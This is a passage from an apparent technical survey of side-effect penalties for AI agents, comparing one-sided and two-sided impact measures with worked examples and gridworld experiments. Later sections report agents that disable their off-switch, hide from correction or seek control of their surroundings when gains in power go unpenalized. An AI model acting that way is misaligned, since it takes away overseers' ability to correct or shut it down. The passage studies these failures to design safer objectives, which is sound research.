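The sign of each source is the plainest choice. If a designer scores a room by its temperature, a one-sided penalty charges the agent for cooling the room and leaves heating free. If the source is minus the temperature, heating costs and cooling is free. Nothing in max(d, 0) favours either sign. Including both sources with equal weight gives

max(d, 0) + max(−d, 0) = |d|

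and the ranking disappears, because one room can match another on both sources only if their temperatures are equal. This makes a useful test for a hidden ranking: add the negative of every source and see whether the penalty changes.

Changing the weights does not affect the preorder as long as they stay positive, but it does change W and the size of every penalty. In the warehouse, equal weights make W slightly higher for the robot's new arrangement than for the old one. With weights of 0.7 for the cupboard and 0.3 for the storeroom, W is 0.09 lower for the new arrangement. The new arrangement has the lower W whenever the cupboard's weight is above 4/7.

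Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so its penalties depend on how finely the designer describes each part of the world. Suppose the description distinguishes ten arrangements of the cupboard and two of the storeroom, which makes 20 states, all reachable at first. If the robot permanently jams the cupboard, 18 of the 20 become unreachable and the penalty is 0.9. If it jams the storeroom instead, 10 become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. Had the designer described the storeroom in more detail than the cupboard, jamming the storeroom would carry the larger penalty.

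Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often value access to some states much more than to others, and suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna said that human preferences could enter an impact measure through the weights on reachable options and through the way the measure represents states.

Larger environments require more such choices. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in gridworlds, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing it over a set of representative states, which a person or an algorithm has to pick. They also define a version for worlds in which the agent can seldom reach exactly the same state twice. It gives the agent partial credit for states that resemble the target, equal to e^(−δ), where δ measures dissimilarity. If a world's only vase is already broken and the designer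 sets δ = 0.1 between broken and intact, the intact state has a reachability of 0.90 and the loss is about 0.10. With δ = 3, the loss is 0.95. The penalty for breaking a vase therefore depends on how much the designer thinks a broken vase resembles an intact one.

Finally, the designer chooses what goes on the list. Adding to the list can make comparable states incomparable, but never the reverse. If the warehouse's owner locked the storeroom to keep out thieves, a source for security belongs on the list, so that unlocking the door is penalized. Without that source, the formula treats easier access as a pure gain.

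### Reversing a reward function

Attainable utility, which scores a state by V_r for each auxiliary reward function r, gives a different result in the negation test. Its hidden ranking of states remains even if a designer pairs every r with its opposite, −r, to try to cancel it.

Let r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, where A and B are places the agent might end up. At first the agent can reach only A, but then it also opens a way to B.

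| Source | Only A reachable | A and B reachable | d when B is added | d when B is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_r | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V_−r | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An agent that wants r goes to A whether or not B is available, so V_r stays at 1. An agent that wants −r could get only −1 before B was added, and can now get 0 by going there. With weights of ½ on r and −r, the one-sided penalty is 0 for adding B and ½ for removing it. The two-sided penalty is ½ for both.

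This happens because attainable utility is defined as a maximum over the available options, and adding options cannot lower a maximum. An action that only adds options therefore cannot lower V_r for any reward function r, so no choice of auxiliary rewards with positive weights can penalize it. To restore |d|, the designer would have to add −V_r, which differs from V_−r, the attainable utility for the reward −r.

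The quantity −V_−r is the worst case, the least r that the agent could end up with. In the example, it is 1 when only A is reachable and falls to 0 when B is added. A one-sided penalty based on worst cases would therefore apply to adding options but not to removing them. With attainable utility, the designer sets the direction of the ranking by scoring each state by its best case.

The formula still ranks states when the reward functions are random. Turner and colleagues drew a random value between 0 and 1 for each state. Such a draw is as likely to produce r as 1 − r, and it carries no information about what people want. But if the agent can choose among n final outcomes with independent random rewards, the best of them is worth n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. W therefore grows with the number of options, so a one-sided penalty ranks states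 with more options higher. In practice, few actions only add options. Opening a door also takes time and moves the agent, so with discounting some values of V_r fall a little while others rise.

### Unlocking a dangerous machine

Under relative reachability, being able to reach more states never counts as worse. That assumption is reasonable for vases and boxes, where losing options usually means damage, but it is less plausible when the new option is dangerous.

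Take a factory hall with a dangerous machine. The machine can be locked, unlocked, scrapped for good, or wrecked in an accident that nobody can undo. The agent can lock and unlock it, scrap it in either condition, and cause an accident once it is unlocked. Against a baseline of "locked", undiscounted relative reachability gives these charges:

| Current state | States still reachable | One-sided penalty |
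|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | all four | 0 |
| Scrapped | only "scrapped" | ¾ |
| Accident | only "accident" | ¾ |

The agent receives no penalty for unlocking the machine, and the same penalty for scrapping it as for causing an accident. A fuller model would penalize the accident more than the scrapping, because an accident that injures workers or burns the hall down would make many more states unreachable. The penalties would still differ only because of lost options, and scrapping the machine would still be heavily penalized even if everyone in the factory wanted it gone.

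With discounting, the one-sided penalty does penalize unlocking, but for the wrong reason. Let γ_r = 0.9 and let each action take one step. Once the machine is unlocked, "locked" is a step further away, so its reachability drops from 1 to 0.9. "Unlocked" rises from 0.9 to 1, "accident" rises from 0.81 to 0.9, and "scrapped" stays at 0.9. The one-sided penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025, which comes entirely from the step needed to lock the machine again. The agent isn't penalized for bringing the accident closer. A two-sided penalty includes that change and comes to 0.0725, but it would penalize bringing something harmless equally close by the same amount.

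The result changes if someone else can start the machine. Suppose that, during the step the agent needs to lock it again, a passer-by causes an accident with probability p. Without discounting, the reachability of "locked" and "scrapped" falls from 1 to 1 − p, and the penalty for leaving the machine unlocked is 2p/4, or 0.01 when p = 0.02. Relative reachability thus treats the passer-by's access to the machine as a hazard but the agent's own access as harmless, because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent will use the machine only when a goal requires it.

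### Whose options count

Both leading measures count what the agent can do. If the warehouse robot locks the storeroom and keeps the only key, it can still open the door at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize it. But the owner can no longer get in without the robot's help. If the sources of value were the places the owner can reach unaided, the same action would be a clear loss.

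One argument for counting the agent's options relies on a repeated game described by Turner and colleagues, in which designers give the agent a reward function, watch what it does and then correct the function. The agent's abilities matter because the designers will want to use them after the correction. As long as people can redirect the agent, its options are also theirs. The argument weakens if the agent can resist correction, a possibility that Turner and colleagues raise, and it doesn't cover things that people want to do without the agent.

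Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that reachability and attainable utility measure lost options "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add that counting accessible states can miss cases where a state remains accessible only because other agents bring it about, while a person's own actions no longer affect whether it happens.

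An alternative that counts people's options appears in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A goal in their framework is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The robot does not try to guess anyone's actual goal. It estimates, for every possible goal g, the chance V(g) that the person would attain it, allowing for human error and for what other people do. The person's power, in bits, is

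log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four outcomes at even odds, has 4 · (½)² = 1 inside the logarithm and so zero bits.

The robot receives a reward for human power, whereas a one-sided penalty would neither reward nor penalize gains. Heitzig and Potham tested this in a gridworld in which a locked door separated a person from a goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told what the person wanted. A robot whose only objective was one-sided relative reachability would have no reason to fetch the key or unlock the door. It would also have no reason to move out of the way, because letting the person through does not affect which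 states the robot itself can reach.

On this measure, extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose a person faces k buttons, each of which achieves a different goal, and sometimes presses the wrong one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the chance of pressing the right one is e^β_h / (e^β_h + k − 1), where β_h expresses how reliably the person chooses. Power is greatest at about k = (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β_h = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about six buttons, which gives the person 1.09 bits. Twenty buttons give only 0.65 bits, about as much as two. The rule that extra options never hurt fails here because it assumes a chooser who always picks the best one.

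A robot that values a person's later power also treats the dangerous machine differently. It weighs the extra option the machine provides against the power the person would lose in an accident. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to hand over the means of self-harm only if it judges the person rational enough and unlikely to use them for that purpose. This is closer to ordinary caution than a penalty of zero, but it depends on the robot's judgement of the person. Counting human options also doesn't guarantee human control over the robot, which might disable its own pause button if it judges its help valuable enough.

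A penalty that counts people's options must also specify whose options count. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment, the influence of the user's actions on later states, in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the condition, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even with the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. A penalty that counted only the user's options would have missed these losses.

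Heitzig and Potham include everyone and give extra weight to people with little power, so that taking away a person's last choice between two options is never worth a gain for someone who already has at least that much. But the neutrality axiom in their 2026 paper requires a person's power to depend on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. The ability to start the dangerous machine therefore adds as much to a person's power as an equally reliable ability to stop it.

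## Whether harm can be singled out without human values

Many researchers wanted side-effect penalties to be neutral about what is good, because they doubted that anyone could fully tell a machine what people value. A one-sided penalty makes neutrality harder, because it has to sort changes into better and worse.

### Why researchers wanted a value-agnostic penalty

In September 2018, shortly before proposing attainable utility, Turner listed requirements for side-effect penalties, including that they be value-agnostic, meaning objective and independent of human goals. Turner took the definition of the opposite term from *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A category is value-laden if an agent can't apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about what people want. For example, it probably matters little if a cancer drug raises a patient's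 thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, but it matters a good deal if the drug raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's mood. An agent can't learn from blood chemistry alone which change matters to people.

Turner's reason was that the penalty is a safeguard in case the agent learns the wrong values, and if the penalty relies on the same learning, one error can make both the values and the penalty wrong. Arbital adds that a broad category can be easier to describe than a narrow one inside it, just as "every possible book" is a shorter description than the text of one particular book. "Any impact" may likewise be simpler to describe than "bad impact", and it would still cover everything people mind. Naiff and Goel also hope that low impact will be an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values.

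Exempting improvements narrows this broad category again. Arbital's *Low impact* uses the example of an AI system ordered to paint all cars pink. People will notice the new colour, and nobody wants the system to prevent that. But the system might also use paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. If the penalty must allow the first consequence because it is fine and forbid the second because it is bad, the designers lose the simplicity that led them to choose low impact.

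### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a value-agnostic one-sided penalty runs as follows:

1. A penalty that exempts improvements must tell better changes from worse ones.
2. Any rule that does this ranks outcomes.
3. A ranking that catches everything people would mind must contain much of what they value.
4. Designers turn to side-effect penalties because they cannot fully specify what people value.
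5. A penalty that exempts improvements and catches every harm therefore needs the knowledge it was meant to replace.

In the 2018 debate with Krakovna, Turner said more briefly that "getting only the bad side effects seems value alignment complete". The term "complete" comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Turner reasoned that anyone with a reliable measure of bad effects could reverse its sign and have an agent maximise the result. That agent would be aligned with human values, provided the measure also indicated which direction was good.

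The first two premises follow from the formula, because the sources of value in a one-sided penalty always supply a ranking. That ranking need not have anything to do with people, so only the third premise involves human values. Undiscounted relative reachability, for instance, ranks states by what the agent can reach from them, and a program can work this out from a model of the world.

A one-sided penalty measured against a single baseline also contains too little information for Turner's sign reversal. Suppose V scores states perfectly by human values and the baseline scores 5. States that score 3, 5, 8 and 100 then have penalties of 2, 0, 0 and 0. An agent that only minimises the penalty can stay at 5 for ever, doing no harm but having no reason to bring about the state that scores 100. Recovering the order of the better states requires a higher baseline. Against a baseline of 100, the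 state that scores 8 has a penalty of 92 and the state that scores 5 has a penalty of 95. A formula that is right for every possible baseline therefore contains all of V, as Turner's claim requires, but one that is right only for the baselines an agent will meet can leave out the order of the better states.

### How much the ranking must contain

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong (2019) argues that a penalty needs some information about human values, but not all of it. Armstrong imagines an AI system with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the builders can't remember which. Whether the system has low impact depends on the answer. But a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, could treat a yellow light in that room as an almost unlimited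 loss, which would make starting the war the low-impact choice. A definition of low impact that had to hold for every utility function would have to hold for this one, so someone has to say which functions are reasonable.

Physical irreversibility doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones either. An agent that crosses a room permanently disturbs the convection currents in the air, but people don't mind. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled another of Armstrong's examples, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary, but could be a real loss if the water is special in some way. Krakovna thought a measure probably couldn't be both useful and value-agnostic.

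Armstrong nevertheless considered the task strictly easier than specifying human values in full. People with very different moral and political views can agree that a robot should spare the vases and ignore the air currents. But Armstrong expected finding the right simplified preferences to be much harder than the rest of the problem.

A small calculation shows where a partial ranking is enough. Suppose a room has ten features, each either intact or damaged, and people say only that intact is better in each case. If everything is intact in the baseline, these ten answers settle every comparison with it, because any other state is worse. But if both states are picked at random from the 1,024 possible ones, the answers settle only about 11 per cent of the comparisons:

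2 · (¾)¹⁰ − (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A partial ranking can't compare the other pairs, so someone would have to say which damage matters more. It therefore suits places that people have already put in good condition, and gives less guidance where much is already broken. In either case, people have to think of the right ten features.

### Options in place of values

Preserving options might spare designers the work of choosing those features. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the idea behind attainable utility is that an action that greatly affects many auxiliary objectives probably also greatly affects the true one. Krakovna (2019), in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, suggested that keeping the ability to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than guaranteeing that an agent learns that goal. Heitzig and Potham count possible goals instead of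 actual ones because preferences change and observers can't identify them with certainty.

This reasoning works better for the size of an effect than for its direction, as the unlocked machine illustrates. A designer who does not penalize extra options assumes that they are rarely bad for people. This assumption is about what people value, although it is much smaller than a full account of their values.

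Options also depend on more than the state of the outside world. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that an AI system preserve a person's options when it is unsure what the person wants. But it argues that external states alone are not enough to judge those options, because interacting with the system also changes what the person believes and prefers. Suppose a system talks someone out of ever wanting to leave home. The person may still be able to reach all the same places, so a measure based on reachable places would show no loss.

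### When a rough ranking is good enough

Turner qualified the claim about value alignment by allowing that an approximation might produce reasonable outcomes for less effort. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, had set a much stricter standard, under which the measure must capture changes to everything a human might care about and leave no edge case in which a "low-impact" action destroys a lot of value. It must also not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

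The more plans an agent compares, the closer its designer must come to this standard. Arbital warns that if a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best may be a close variant that the definition fails to cover. Suppose one plan in a thousand does harm that the ranking misses, and that such plans earn slightly more task reward than harmless ones. An agent that compares ten randomly drawn plans will find a harmful one about 1 per cent of the time. An agent that compares ten thousand will almost certainly find one, and will choose it. The same approximation may therefore work for a household robot and fail for a far more capable planner.

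Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, questioned what a penalty would add if it already had to capture basically everything people care about. On AXRP, Krakovna tentatively answered that a reward function with a separate, explicit part for low impact might be easier for people to interpret. Arbital suggests a use that doesn't require the measure to rank effects as better or worse. The measure sorts a plan's effects by size, and human operators decide case by case which of the large ones are acceptable. The measure must still detect the important effects.

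Turner's argument is therefore strongest against a penalty that must catch every harm by itself, however hard the agent searches. It doesn't rule out a rough penalty that prevents common damage in familiar surroundings.

### The plant that made less waste

Lindner and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that measures which ignore value lead agents to behave badly. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. The designers penalize the system for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline of an idle plant. The system can choose among reactions, some of which produce harmless waste such as oxygen, while others produce toxic waste.

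Suppose two reactions each make 10 tonnes of product a day, and each tonne of product earns 1 unit of reward. Reaction A also releases 5 tonnes of oxygen, while reaction B releases 2 tonnes of waste, 1.8 of which are toxic.

| Choice | Total waste | Toxic waste | Reward, penalty on mass | Reward, penalty on toxic waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 5 | 0 | 10 − 5β | 10 |
| Reaction B | 2 | 1.8 | 10 − 2β | 10 − 1.8β |
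| Idle plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty on mass, the system ranks reaction B above reaction A for every positive β, and once β exceeds 5, it shuts the plant down. Because no positive β leads it to choose the harmless reaction A, Lindner and colleagues say that tuning the penalty weight doesn't solve the problem. With the penalty on toxic waste, the system chooses reaction A for every positive β.

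Exempting improvements from the penalty would not help. The idle plant releases no waste, so every tonne released counts as a loss, and the one-sided and two-sided penalties are equal. The better result in the last column comes from using a different source of value, and someone had to know that toxicity matters more than mass to choose it.

Relative reachability doesn't weigh waste, so it might avoid this mistake. If the toxic waste killed all the fish in a river, states with living fish would become unreachable and the penalty would rise. But this works only if the designers included the fish in their description of the world.

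Lindner and colleagues also consider a good side effect. Suppose the system finds that it can capture 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide during its other work without giving anything up. Under a two-sided penalty on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, the penalty for capture would be 3β, so the system would leave the gas alone. A one-sided penalty that counts less carbon dioxide as better wouldn't penalize capture, but it would give the system no reason to do it. Lindner and colleagues want the system to capture the gas, and for that it would need a reward for improvements. Whether less carbon dioxide is better also depends on the place. Growers add it to greenhouses to feed their plants, and there the same one-sided penalty would let a robot remove it without being penalized.

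Weather presents a similar difficulty, because an agent that moves about changes it in ways nobody minds, but people would mind if the agent caused a hurricane. If the measure can't distinguish the two, a heavy penalty stops the agent from moving, and a light one may let it cause the hurricane. Designers can build such distinctions into the sources of value, according to Lindner and colleagues. However, choosing sources that are right in every state raises the old problem of specifying a reward, which they consider unsolved. Their examples show that the size of an effect alone is a poor guide to harm, but don't establish how much information about values would be enough.

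### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, combined the two complaints in comments on Turner's proposals in 2018 and in a newsletter in March 2019. Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent any catastrophic outcome, and still let the AI system do useful work.

Shah illustrated the problem with a deliberately bad penalty. Suppose an agent can get a reward of at most 1 by acting and always gets 0 by doing nothing. The penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for any other course of action. Acting then brings at most −1, so the agent never acts. The penalty needs no information about human values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but it makes the agent useless. Removing the penalty would not need that information either, but it would permit every catastrophe as well as all useful work.

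Shah also gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players of the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its direct physical effects could have been exactly the same as in our world. A measure with no information about values would have to treat the two cases alike, so it would either forbid a harmless program in our world or permit a catastrophe in the other.

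Turner replied that human goals are not like this. A low-impact program could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve their goals. Another participant suggested that a single event could permanently ruin the goal of never causing extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people's basic goals take this form, because one past instance would then have partly ruined the universe forever, and thought it more plausible that people want as little suffering as possible. This may be right, but it is a claim about what people value, so a measure that relies on it isn't fully independent of human values, though it uses less knowledge of them than a complete ranking would.

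Shah acknowledged having no proof, and later described the argument as a challenge that any proposed measure should answer. Turner pointed out that nobody had described a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and warned that premature claims of impossibility had already held back work on impact measures. But Turner later stopped using the 2018 list of requirements as a guide and said Shah's three requirements were about right.

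*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a related conflict between safety and usefulness. Developers can reduce the risks of a badly specified reward by keeping a trained system close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit how much value the system can produce. The paper suggests learning human preferences while the system operates as one possible solution.

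Experiments with impact measures have not settled Shah's claim. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that these measures are still limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state. In a gridworld, the designer has already decided what makes up a state, and therefore which differences can count.

### A list of permitted changes

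Designers can also write part of the ranking by hand. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a whitelist of changes that an agent may make without penalty. Any other change to an object carries a penalty. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probability that each one belongs to each class. If it breaks a vase, its confidence that the object is a vase might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, while its confidence that the object is a heap of shards rises by the same amount. The penalty is proportional to the 0.9 of probability that moved from one class to the other.

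People can teach the agent the list by showing it videos of acceptable changes. Permission applies in one direction only, so an agent that may mend vases does not automatically have permission to break them. If the agent may turn A into B and B into C, it may also turn A into C. Leaving an object as it is also carries no penalty, so the list amounts to a preorder over kinds of objects.

Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly and had no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of perceptual noise, the agent with a whitelist completed every level without side effects. However, the simulation supplied the object classes, so the test shows what a whitelist can do once someone has chosen suitable classes.

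In Turner's view, an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This holds only if the agent recognises changes as changes, and Turner lists cases where it doesn't. Wiping a hard drive with a strong magnet brings no penalty, because the object is still a hard drive. An agent may learn to see a tiled floor as separate tiles, and then no longer count removing them as breaking up the floor. It might also make a forbidden change so slowly that the method counts it as noise in the agent's perception and reduces the penalty.

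The basic version also encourages the agent to interfere, perhaps even by putting objects in protective storage. Turner noted that designers could add an inaction baseline, penalising only changes beyond the number that would have happened anyway.

Even a cautious list of permitted changes can block good plans if it is too short. Curing cancer would lengthen lives and lower hospital incomes, and people would have to permit these and many other changes. Arbital warns against permitting everything that follows from a completed task, because that would also allow the self-copying paint. TurnTrout worries that a whitelist could leave people stuck in a tolerable but inferior future, and suggests that the agent propose additions when a missing permission blocks an otherwise good plan. The agent would have to be indifferent to the answer, or it would have a reason to manipulate the people it asks.

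## When the agent's own gains in power are free

Relative reachability and attainable utility both score a state by how much the agent can do from there. A one-sided penalty based on either measure therefore does not apply when the agent becomes more capable, for example by making sure nobody can switch it off. In 2019 two teams tested such penalties in a gridworld with an off-switch, and both found agents that disabled the switch.

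### Why disabling the switch counts as an improvement

An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal. Models of the problem usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates Turner's argument that agents tend to avoid such states because those states close off options. Almost every source of value is therefore lowest when the agent is off.

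Suppose the operators of a factory robot are about to switch it off. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, so shutdown is the baseline. Let the only source of value be an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the robot is running. With γ = 0.996, a robot that runs for ever collects 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and a robot that is off collects 0. If the robot disables the switch, then

d = V(baseline) − V(current) = 0 − 250 = −250

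The two-sided penalty is 250 and the one-sided penalty is max(−250, 0) = 0. Raising the weight β doesn't help, because β multiplies zero. (In the split form of the formula, the half-strength reward for raising the source cancels the half-strength two-sided penalty.) The one-sided penalty gives the robot no motive to disable the switch, but the task does, because the robot earns no reward while it is off.

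Turner and colleagues conceded that penalizing gains looks odd at first, because nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. They answered that designers need the agent to stay able to pursue the corrected goal and people to stay able to make the correction. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid correction keeps all its abilities, so a one-sided penalty doesn't penalize it for hiding.

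In a worked example from Turner's original 2018 proposal, an agent stands in a row of three squares, and its auxiliary goals are to be in the left, middle or right square, each worth 1. The agent puts the chance that a person will switch it off at 95 per cent. In those cases, disabling the switch raises the attainable value of every goal from 0 to 1, so the two-sided charge is 0.95. The proposal divides this by the charge for a small reference action, here 0.5, which gives 1.9. No plan can earn more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The charge for switching itself off is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, because in 5 per cent of cases nobody would have pressed the switch.

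Making the penalty one-sided in the same example lowers it from 1.9 to 0 for disabling the switch but leaves it at 0.1 for the agent switching itself off. The two-sided penalty exceeds the gain from disabling the switch even when shutdown is unlikely. If shutdown has probability p, disabling the switch adds at most p to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 2p.

### The ablation

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

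- The agent can push a crate into a corner for good on its way to the goal.
- It can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- It can disable its off-switch. If it doesn't do so within two steps, the episode ends.
- It can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- It can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or rescuing the vase. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent did not observe that deduction. In the off-switch level, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

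For each trial the team drew 30 random auxiliary reward functions. An agent learned the attainable utilities by Q-learning over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight 0.67. The team then changed one design choice at a time, a procedure called ablation. Most variants planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. The exceptions were the agent with no penalty and a version that learned without a model and compared acting with waiting over only one step.

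| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method: two-sided, stepwise inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, but one-sided | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, but with a one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, but with the starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, but with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
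| Relative reachability: one-sided, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The one-sided variant fails only the off-switch level. It differs from the full method only in the function f, so the failure can be attributed to f, although the evidence comes from a level with about 19 states and an agent that could foresee everything in it. The results also confirm the earlier finding about vases, that with a stepwise baseline neither kind of penalty leads to offsetting.

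Relative reachability failed two levels. The other rows of the table suggest that it failed the vase level because of its inaction baseline and the switch level because its penalty is one-sided. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five levels with a stepwise baseline and a two-sided penalty. Turner reprinted the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but stated this expectation as fact and dropped relative reachability from the table. Neither text includes results for that combination.

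### Why a one-step comparison fails

The version with a one-step comparison also disabled the switch, although its penalty was two-sided. The reason lies in the definition of attainable utility as the most reward the agent could still collect. In the off-switch level the agent has two steps in which to act. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step of running, the two values are:

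- disable the switch now: 1/(1 − γ) = 250
- wait one step, then act as well as possible: γ/(1 − γ) = 249

The difference is only 1 because the penalty compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a step later, which leaves out shutdown. An inaction rollout fixes this. The agent in the simulated future keeps waiting until it is shut down, so the penalty compares 250 with 0.

Turner and colleagues divide the charge by the value left after waiting, here 249. Reaching the goal carries a charge as well, because it ends the episode and so brings every auxiliary value down to zero. After division that charge is 1. Ignoring discounting and the small charges for moving about, the agent's total for disabling the switch and reaching the goal comes to roughly the following, against 0 for doing nothing:

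| Penalty | Charge for disabling | Charge for finishing | Total with β = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, one step | 0.004 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two-sided, with rollout | 1 | 1 | −0.34 |
| One-sided, with rollout | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

These rough figures agree with the paper's report that the one-step agent leaves the switch alone only when β exceeds 1. At those weights, however, it never ends an episode by reaching a goal. The figures also suggest that the full method, which uses rollouts, works only when β is between about ½ and 1. At lower values the total is not negative, and at 1 or above the agent does not finish ordinary levels.

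### The DeepMind test

Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch level separately, using Q-learning agents and their own implementations of the measures. They ran relative reachability with and without discounting, and both versions gave the results below. They ran attainable utility only with discounting.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of return | leaves the switch | leaves the switch |
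| Relative reachability, one-sided | leaves the switch | disables it |
| Relative reachability, two-sided | leaves the switch | leaves the switch |
| Attainable utility, one-sided | leaves the switch | disables it |
| Attainable utility, two-sided | leaves the switch | leaves the switch |

The inaction column confirms the ablation result with a different measure, baseline and code. The team had no result for the stepwise baseline because their rollout method assumes a deterministic environment, and this one is stochastic.

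The first row shows, as the ablation could not, that an asymmetric measure can protect the switch, since difficulty of return did. A likely explanation is that an agent with a disabled switch can no longer reach the baseline, in which the agent is off, and so receives the maximum penalty. The measure depends on whether the agent can get back, so gaining options elsewhere doesn't lower the penalty. But the same measure failed to keep the box out of the corner.

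The two studies had different results with the starting-state baseline. In the DeepMind test, every penalty with that baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible, according to Krakovna and colleagues. In Turner and colleagues' test, the starting-state agent disabled the switch, and they give the same reason as for the one-step agent. The penalty weights may explain part of the difference. Turner and colleagues fixed β at 0.67 and report that their agent would have left the switch alone with β above 1. The DeepMind team searched weights from 0.1 to 300 for the one with the best performance, and in this level an agent that does nothing performs best. The same search couldn't help the one-sided penalties with the inaction baseline, because they don't penalize disabling the switch at any weight.

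The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the contrast between the two kinds of penalty doesn't hold in an older gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues. Shutdown has a value of zero only if the designer ends the episode or sets the value to zero. With random rewards between 0 and 1 per state, an agent stuck forever in one square would collect about half a point per step, or 125 in total. The agent would then gain less by escaping, so a two-sided penalty for escaping would be smaller.

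Both teams used a level in which shutdown comes after two steps whatever the agent does. Operators more often switch a system off because of something it did. Suppose they would have left an idle agent running, but this one has alarmed them and they reach for the switch. With a value of 250 for running and 0 for being off, the charges are:

| Baseline | Agent's choice | d | One-sided | Two-sided |
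|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | accept shutdown | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Inaction since the start | disable the switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollout | accept shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollout | disable the switch | −250 | 0 | 250 |

Under the inaction baseline, both penalties now give the agent a reason to disable the switch, because the idle agent in the comparison is still running. Only the two-sided penalty with a stepwise baseline protects the switch. Krakovna gave up the stepwise baseline in 2020 because of the open door and red light cases, but the inaction baseline, which handles those cases, doesn't protect the switch.

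Krakovna raised a related worry in a note to the AXRP interview. An agent with an incentive to interfere may seek control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options. A one-sided penalty does not apply to gaining that control, as long as the agent loses no options in the process.

### What it costs to charge for gains

Right after reporting their off-switch results, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalising only decreases does. In the 2018 debate, Krakovna had called this a large drawback to accept for the sake of interruptibility. A more specialised technique might deal with the survival incentive, and designers should look for one before accepting a penalty that restricts the agent in everything it does.

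Turner denied that there was much of a trade-off, because the penalty for avoiding shutdown would still far exceed an impact allowance large enough for useful work. Turner also thought that letting an agent gain power without penalty leaves no room for error in the rest of the measure, because an agent of potentially vast ability could exploit any flaw. Designers have more margin for error with an agent that gains little power.

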